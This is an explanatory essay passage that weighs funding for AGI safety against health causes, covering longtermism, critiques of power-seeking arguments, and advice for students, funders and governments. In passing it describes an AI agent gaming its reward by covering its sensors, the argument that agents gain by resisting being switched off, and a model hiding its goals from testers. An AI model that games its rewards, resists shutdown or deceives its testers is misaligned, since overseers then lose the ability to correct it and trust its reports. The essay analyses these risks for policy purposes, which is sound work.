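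Malaria charities have unforeseeable effects too, since a child they save may grow up to do great good or great harm. But we have no particular reason to expect harm, so we can do little except ignore such possibilities. Safety work can backfire in a more specific way, because making a model easier to control also makes it easier to sell, which can speed up AI development. Funders can allow for this by preferring work that does little to speed up AI, such as outside testing or research on detecting hidden goals.

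### Do future people count?

Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is one of the most important moral tasks of our time. Its supporters argue that a person's suffering matters just as much in 500 years as it does today, that far more people could live in the future than are alive now, and that we can affect their future. If survival would allow another trillion people to live, AGI safety work would need to lower the risk of extinction by only about 1 in 500 million to match the near-term project, a reduction 125 times smaller than the original requirement.

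People who hold the person-affecting view reject this because nobody is worse off for never having existed. Others accept that future people count but doubt that anyone can predict how to help them. For example, someone in 1526 who wanted to help people in 2026 would probably have done best by helping their neighbours.

The philosopher David Thorstad raised a different objection in a 2023 paper, "High Risk, Low Reward". If the risk of extinction is 20% every century, humanity could expect to last only about five centuries in total (1 ÷ 0.20), even if it were certain to survive this one. At 1%, it could expect a hundred. People who think the world is very dangerous should therefore expect a short future, unless they think the danger will soon fall and stay low. Many longtermists do think so, and some hope that safe AGI would protect humanity afterwards. Even if the risk stayed at 20%, five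 centuries at today's population would contain about twelve times as many years of life as people now alive have left. That is a strong reason to care about extinction, but it is far less than the astronomical amounts of future life in the usual argument.

A foundation doesn't need longtermism to justify funding AGI safety, because even a very small reduction in risk is worth funding when counting only the eight billion people alive today. Longtermism matters more for someone who thinks the danger is small or the research is weak, because the number of people who could live in the future can make up for a very small chance of success.

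### What if the arguments for danger are weak?

The 5% danger in the example is people's judgement, based partly on arguments that critics think are faulty. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the claim that advanced AI would try to gain power because power helps with almost any goal. He points out that this doesn't easily follow. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone predicting a catastrophe has to show that AI systems would want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it.

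One argument for this is based on training mistakes. Researchers rewarded an AI agent for seeing few dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Thorstad replies that such examples come from very simple systems, while language models understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

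Another argument, made by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, is mathematical. They imagined an AI agent that can enter various states, one of which is being switched off for good. They proved that for most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, the agent does better by staying on, because that leaves it more options. Thorstad objects that the number of such shuffles is little evidence of what goals a trained system will have. A decent person is unlikely to harm an old lady crossing the road, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her.

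His objection to the theorem is convincing, because developers don't choose an AI's goals at random. His evidence from GPT-4o is weaker, because a model can explain why an action is wrong and still take it when working alone on a long task. METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Even if an argument fails, its conclusion could still be true.

Thorstad concludes that governments and donors who take this danger so seriously need an equally strong argument that it is real, and that doubts about it make poverty, global health and climate change more attractive causes. How much more attractive they become depends on how far the doubts lower the probability. Suppose three of the five percentage points come from AI seeking power and the other two from people misusing AI. Halving the risk from AI seeking power lowers the total to 3.5%, and a $10 million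 grant has to remove 1/14,000 of the danger instead of 1/20,000. That would rarely change a decision. If the doubts instead lowered the whole danger to 0.05%, the grant would have to remove 1/200 of it, and few grants would do that.

The risk of misuse also doesn't depend on the arguments he criticises, or even on AGI. Some of the safety work would therefore be useful even if AGI never arrived, a benefit the calculation above doesn't include.

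### Splitting money between causes

A large funder has a good reason to support several causes even if it is certain about its values, because the best opportunities in any field run out. Suppose each doubling of a field's budget does about as much good as the previous one, and doubling the budget for AGI safety is worth three times as much as doubling the budget for some area of global health. The best split then gives safety three times the total budget of health. If safety has $200 million and health has $100 million, a funder with another $100 million should give all of it to safety. If another donor first adds $300 million to safety, safety is less neglected, so the funder should give it only $25 million and give health $75 million, even though the funder's values haven't changed.

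Uncertainty about values is harder to handle. Suppose a funder gives longtermism a 10% chance of being right, and by longtermist standards safety work does 125 times as much good as the alternative. If the funder multiplies the two, longtermism gets a weight of 12.5 and the other views barely affect the decision. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord have suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral view has seats in proportion to its probability. Longtermists would hold a tenth of the seats and might bargain for a tenth of the budget, or for full funding of a small programme they care about most.

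The parliament prevents one view from winning just by claiming enormous stakes, but it also ignores real differences in stakes unless the members bargain about them. There is no agreed way to put moral views on a common scale, so a funder that uses fixed shares at least avoids basing its whole budget on a conversion rate it made up.

One person can't sensibly split a career the same way. Somebody who spends a tenth of each week on AI safety will probably never get good at it. But other people are already spread across many causes, so each person can specialise while society keeps a mixture.

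### What can't wait for better evidence?

Some preparation for AGI would be useful even if AGI never came. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that American and British civil servants who work on sensitive subjects can't easily use the best publicly available AI models. Fixing that would improve ordinary government work now and help officials keep up if AI started to advance much faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse also recommend AI tools that check facts and arguments. In an experiment they cite, brief conversations with GPT-4 lowered people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months.

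MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss how to prepare for a period in which AI does so much research that a century of technical progress happens within ten years. They consider the objection that most preparation can wait, since well-behaved superintelligent AI could solve the remaining problems. They agree in some cases, such as drug discovery. If AI will soon be much better at finding new drugs, searching by hand today helps only the patients who need treatment before then. They give four main reasons why other work can't wait.

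- Some problems arrive before the AI that could solve them. A small group could use moderately advanced AI to seize power, and would then control whatever AI came next.
- Rules made now can last a long time. The main treaty on outer space has hardly changed in nearly sixty years, and countries may agree on new rules by about 2027.
- Treaties, elections and training take years, and better AI would not necessarily shorten them much.
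- Rivals can agree to share power only while neither knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything, but the winner of a race would have no reason to share.

The same reasoning applies to AI researchers. They can influence companies today by refusing to work for reckless ones, but they will lose that power once AI can do their jobs.

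MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that we lose little by doing much of this preparation if nothing happens, and compare it to buying home insurance before you see smoke. The comparison suits a rule that takes effect only under certain conditions, such as a promise to pause if tests show that a model has dangerous abilities. It suits a career less well, because someone who spends ten years preparing for the settlement of other star systems can't get those years back. It also doesn't help legislators choose which policies to pass first, and they have time for only a few.

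Only some of their suggestions would appeal to people with different views. For example, they propose speeding up progress on algorithms now, so that less sudden improvement remains for later and the period of fastest change is less abrupt. Someone who thinks safety research needs more time, as Lifland does, would consider that dangerous. Better security at AI companies, screening of DNA orders and honest reporting of accidents are easier to agree on, because they reduce harm whether AGI comes in 2030, in 2065 or never.

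### How a student might choose

A student who starts work now may retire around 2066. AGI has roughly a 60% chance of arriving before then, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, though perhaps only near the end of the student's career. The Metaculus median is much earlier, about seven years into that career. A ten-year training plan makes sense on the first timetable but would finish too late on the second. A student who can't decide between the two could reasonably learn computer security, statistics or how to draft laws, because employers need these skills now and so do AI safety groups.

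Talent can matter more than the ranking of causes. If AI safety offers twice as much good per average worker, but a particular student would be five times as productive at improving cancer screening, the student should work on screening. Much also depends on whether somebody equally good would otherwise take the job, as in the earlier calculation about saving ten minutes a day. A few months of trying the work will usually teach the student more about this than another year of reading forecasts.

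The student should reconsider if AI safety employers start turning away many excellent applicants, because one more applicant would then add little. The student should also reconsider if AI's ability to do research by itself rises sharply, because that would leave less time for training and might make a job in government or security more useful than one in the laboratory.

### How a funder might choose

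The foundation with $10 million can ask each applicant how the work would remove at least one part in 20,000 of the danger. Nobody can answer precisely, but asking helps identify proposals that have no plausible way to affect what AI companies do. If no safety proposal passes and a health charity has room for more money, the foundation should fund the charity. A larger funder can support both safety work and the charity, and can pay for tests of which safety methods work, since it knows least about how effective they are.

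More money from other donors could change the answer sooner than any forecast. In the example, the grant saves an expected 4,000 lives when the field spends $1 billion a year. If donations from newly rich AI employees raised that to $4 billion, the grant would increase spending by only 0.25% and save an expected 1,000 lives, half as many as the near-term project. Raising the forecast chance of AGI from 10% to 20% would only double the grant's value. Evidence that safety methods fail on more capable models could make a grant much less valuable, unless the money went into finding better methods.

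### How a government might choose

A government can do things that donors can't, such as requiring companies to let outsiders test their models. It also uses a higher price for a life. Lowering the chance that everyone dies by 1 in 4 million would save, in expectation, about 85 of the 340 million people in the United States. At $13 million each, that is worth $1.1 billion to the American government, even if it cares only about Americans now alive. A donor who could save lives elsewhere for $5,000 each would pay only $10 million for the same reduction, even counting all 8 billion people in the world. So a government can have good reason to pay for safety work that a careful charity would turn down, provided the work has some effect.

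Governments also have to answer to people who are suffering now and who never agreed to have their welfare weighed against other goals. That is a reason to enforce laws on biased hiring and dangerous chatbots even if spending on AGI safety does more good per dollar. The laws in California and Europe show that one government can address both these harms and AGI safety.

Officials find it hard to notice when modest advances have added up to a serious change. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest choosing a trigger in advance, such as AI automating half the work of machine-learning researchers. A government could prepare limits on the fastest forms of development and apply them when companies reach that point. Evidence that a model had deliberately hidden its goals from its testers would justify acting earlier. If AI agents stopped getting better at doing whole jobs for several years, despite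 much larger investment, the government could move some of its AGI experts to problems with existing systems and keep a smaller team watching for change.
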